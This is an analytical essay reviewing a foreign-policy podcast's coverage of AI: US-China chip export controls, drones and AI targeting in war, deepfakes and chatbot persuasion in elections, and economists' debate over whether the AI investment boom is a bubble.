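A speaker in Columbia SIPA's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2026) put China five to seven years behind the United States and its allies on advanced AI chips, close to Miller's 2024 estimate. The same speaker said that Chinese companies and the Chinese military were complaining that a shortage of chips limited what they could deploy. Two years of heavy investment have not closed the gap, though China has had to match the progress of the United States and its allies to keep the gap from widening.

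The forecast for models appears to have held up less well. In July 2025 CNAS expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly hindered China. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind, although American companies also had stronger models they had not released.

Miller and the researcher Lennart Heim discussed one explanation in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Chinese companies had a large stockpile of powerful chips, and the leading models of the time needed only about 20,000 chips to train. The controls would hurt more if training came to require millions. They might also hurt after training, when a company needs enough chips to serve all its users. This explanation implies that the controls work with a delay, which is plausible, but it also lets their defenders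 dismiss any Chinese success as too early to count. If the gap stays at a few months while American computing clusters grow much larger, that would be strong evidence against it.

The controls also loosened. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with Biden-era limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China, then reversed the decision (Phenomenal World, 2025). The H20 is not among Nvidia's best chips for training, but it is very good at inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A shortage of chips for inference might have hurt China most. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. These changes prevented a fair test of CNAS's forecast, which had assumed that the controls would have more effect over time.

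Miller had anticipated this better than anyone else on the programme. When Agrawal asked what Trump's appointments meant for chips, Miller said the cabinet was so divided that the president would have "wide latitude", and that businesses would lobby whoever was in office. Scharre's plan to manage AI through hardware needs a government that will keep the best chips off the market for years, even when the country's largest company wants to sell them. Beijing may now be more consistent than Washington. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allows the sale, and Brookings finds that they have good reason to keep building a supply chain that needs no foreign suppliers.

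## What does AI change in war, elections, work and the economy?

Agrawal devoted one full episode to AI in war in 2025 and another to the AI economy. Elections came up only in one audience question, in 2023. No FP Live episode up to June 2026 has AI and jobs as its declared subject, which is odd because listeners may feel AI's effect on work so directly. Foreign Policy's description of the Davos panel on cybersecurity doesn't mention AI either.

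### War

In June 2025 Agrawal asked Mara Karlin whether countries and their policymakers are prepared for wars fought with drones and AI. As an assistant secretary of defense, Karlin had led the writing of the Pentagon's 2022 National Defense Strategy, so answering "no" would have partly meant criticizing her own work.

The episode came out ten days after Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones hidden in trucks, and a month after India and Pakistan used drones against each other. Foreign Policy recommended articles on both conflicts. One of them, Stephen Walt's "Ukraine's Drone Attack Doesn't Matter", obviously disagreed with the episode's premise. The reading list for Alondra Nelson's interview had no such obvious dissent.

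Agrawal's question would have been sharper if its premise had separated drones from AI. Cheap drones had already changed the fighting before AI did much of the flying. In mid-2025 people still flew most of the drones in Ukraine, watching through a camera and steering by radio. Jamming cuts the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. Image-recognition software can then steer the drone over the last few hundred metres without a pilot. But both armies also got round jamming by connecting drone and pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI.

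Preparing for drones is largely a matter of cost and production. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, roughly a hundred times as much as the Iranian-designed Shahed drone it may have to shoot down. A country that defends itself this way can run out of interceptors long before its enemy runs out of drones. To prepare for AI, an army needs to know how often its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and whether an officer has time to check a suggested target before approving it.

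The episode notes include Agrawal's question but not Karlin's reply. Her essay "The Return of Total War", published in Foreign Affairs the previous autumn, suggests she would have resisted treating technology as the main change. It argued that countries were again fighting with all the resources of their societies. On that view, ammunition factories and the number of people a country can mobilise matter as much as its software.

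The Pentagon updated its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023, while Karlin was there. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Whether that is enough preparation depends on what "appropriate" means when software can suggest targets faster than officers can examine them.

Later evidence suggests that many governments were not ready for drones. By January 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, drones were a defining weapon in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and the pace of change had surprised many people. Both states and armed groups were racing to mass-produce them.

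The United States' readiness for AI is harder to judge. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe the campaign in Iran as the United States' first full-scale AI war. Manson's book is about Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. The military is already testing fully autonomous weapons. Yet the public still doesn't know which decisions the military has automated in Iran or how well the software performs there. American forces were evidently prepared to use AI, but they may not have been prepared to catch its mistakes.

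The Iran war was a real case on which Agrawal could repeat his question to Karlin, but none of FP Live's many episodes on the war up to early June 2026 has a title about AI.

### Elections

In August 2023 Amelia Lester, then Foreign Policy's executive editor, hosted an ask-me-anything episode with Agrawal. One question was whether generative AI and deepfakes would "constitute a significant risk for democracies". Foreign Policy's page for the episode doesn't summarise his answer, so it doesn't establish his view. The question does at least show that his audience was worried well before the large round of elections in 2024.

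Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, a liberal party leader, seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's, which had led most polls for months, and nobody has shown that the recording decided the result.

Later fakes had less effect. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. Biden won it easily, and federal regulators fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won by a landslide.

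Famous cases can mislead, because they are often the ones journalists caught. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from the 2024 elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive. In India, for example, parties used AI to make dead leaders appear to address their supporters. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that the people behind the deceptive uses could have made similar content cheaply without AI. A misleading caption on a real photograph often works just as well, since much political misinformation reaches people who already want to believe it.

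In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. This was the most serious disruption of the period, and it didn't depend on deepfakes either.

This evidence is reassuring about fake recordings but less so about two other risks. The first is that politicians can now dismiss real evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris. The second, which the audience's question also covered, is that generative AI can persuade voters without impersonating anyone. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that a short conversation with a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland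 the shifts were around ten points. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and many voters wouldn't, so the effect in a real campaign is probably smaller. Still, the early worry about deepfakes may have focused attention on the less important danger.

### How Jared Bernstein identifies a bubble

When Agrawal asked Bernstein in October 2025 whether the AI boom was a bubble, many investors already thought it was. WRUR's *Is the AI boom an AI bubble?* (2025), a radio interview with Bernstein from two weeks earlier, cites a Bank of America survey in which more than half of global fund managers said AI stocks were in a bubble. Agrawal's follow-up about what happens if the bubble pops was therefore the more useful of his two opening questions.

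Bernstein and his co-author, the economist Ryan Cummings, judge whether AI is a bubble by comparing what the large cloud companies and AI developers are spending, and expect to spend, with what they could plausibly earn. High share prices alone wouldn't show a bubble, because investors may be right to expect high profits. Bernstein told the economist Paul Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that the gap between spending and plausible earnings first made them suspect one. They had made the argument in a New York Times essay two weeks before the FP Live episode, and Foreign Policy recommended the essay to listeners.

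In late 2025, large technology companies were each spending between $72 billion and $125 billion a year on AI chips and data centres, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). OpenAI's revenue was heading towards $20 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What are the implications if the AI boom turns to bust*, a November 2025 interview with Cummings. The smallest of those budgets was more than three times that revenue.

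This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because OpenAI is only one seller of AI and a data centre earns money for years after its owner pays for it. If a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, it must earn $20 billion a year just to recover the cost, before it pays for electricity, staff or interest. That is still about as much as OpenAI was expected to take in from all its customers. If the company spends another $100 billion the next year, the amount it must recover each year doubles.

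Neither economist treats this as proof of a bubble. Cummings thinks a bubble is much more likely than not, but says nobody can be certain, since the market would react quickly if everyone agreed there was one. The main uncertainty is future revenue. If businesses are only beginning to get productivity gains from AI, estimates based on today's sales could be far too low.

Bernstein accepts much of this. He expects AI to raise productivity significantly, perhaps transformationally, but still thinks investors are probably paying too much. Both can be true because a technology can enrich its users without enriching the companies that paid for it. Krugman points out that this happened with the internet, when the biggest spenders captured little of the gain.

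Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gave Krugman a reason to expect the same from AI. Google came to dominate search because nearly everyone used it, but a customer who finds one chatbot too expensive can easily switch to another. Many people will also find that an older, cheaper model is good enough. Switching chatbots and using older models would both hold prices down, however useful the models become.

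Furman is nonetheless reluctant to call AI a bubble. He thought Tesla was one in April 2017, when its market value passed Ford's and General Motors', and its shares have since risen about 2,000 percent. Even a later collapse wouldn't make his call correct. He adds that a small chance of one AI company taking over much of the economy could justify an enormous valuation today. This argument is reasonable for a single company but weak for the whole industry, because the companies can't all do that.

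It is also the argument that a sceptical interviewer most needed to put to Bernstein. Foreign Policy's notes do not record whether Agrawal did. Their reading list includes Bernstein's essay and an article called "American AI Is High on Its Own Supply", and none of the titles suggests a defence of the boom.

### How a fall would spread

Share prices affect the rest of the economy because people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, notes that American shares already cost more relative to company earnings than they did in 1929. He argues that only very large profits in the coming years would justify such prices. Economists often estimate that households cut their spending by around three cents for each dollar of share value they lose. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending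 by about $300 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of the American economy.

A fall would also stop much of the construction. Ron Hetrick, a labour economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complains that "we have starved everything to feed one mouth", meaning that other industries have gone without investment for three years while money poured into AI. If he is right, few of them would be ready to take on the workers and capital that AI companies no longer wanted.

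How much damage a crash would do depends heavily on who financed the boom. When Bernstein first wrote about the bubble, companies such as Meta and Amazon were funding much of their spending with cash from their other businesses, so a crash would have hurt their shareholders most. By November 2026 the companies were borrowing much more, and this had begun to worry him. A company that borrows to build a data centre must repay the loan even if the data centre earns little. If it can't, banks, pension funds and other lenders lose money, and they may then cut credit to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

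### The boom a year later

There had been no crash by November 2026, when Bernstein told Krugman that AI was "probably a bubble". He cited the industry's capital spending of more than $1 trillion, according to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026). If everything bought with that money wore out evenly over five years, the owners would have to recover $200 billion a year.

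Revenue has grown too, and the large technology companies are reporting strong profits. The dispute is now partly about how much of that income is real. Ruchir Sharma, the investor Agrawal interviewed about capitalism in 2024, criticised the boom in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, lists circular financing among his main concerns. In such a deal, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends the money on the same company's computing services. The cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

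Sharma also expects off-balance-sheet leases and other hidden debts to add about $3 trillion to what the industry owes over the next decade. He attributes more than half of American corporate profits to the government's deficit, which exceeds 6 percent of GDP. The reasoning is that when a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the difference becomes income for households and companies. AI companies' earnings may therefore look healthier than they would without the deficit.

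Sharma suggests a specific trigger for a crash, which comparing spending with earnings doesn't provide. He thinks bond investors, alarmed by government debt, could demand higher interest rates, which would stop companies that depend on borrowing from expanding further. That is plausible, though high deficits have worried bond investors for years without causing such a crisis.

Krugman sees one sign that points the other way, which is the lack of a popular craze for AI investment. In the late 1990s, by contrast, American bars showed financial news instead of sport, and before 2008 there were television shows about buying and reselling houses. Established companies are doing most of the AI spending. This may mean fewer small investors would be ruined, but it is weaker evidence that the spending is wise, since experienced executives can also overbuild when each fears falling behind the others.

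Sharma expects a crash to spread from the United States to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and then to companies further down the supply chain. Taiwan's hold on chipmaking gives it leverage while demand is high, but would leave it badly exposed if American companies stopped ordering. Agrawal did not ask Bernstein about other countries in his two opening questions, although that was the obvious next question for a foreign policy programme.
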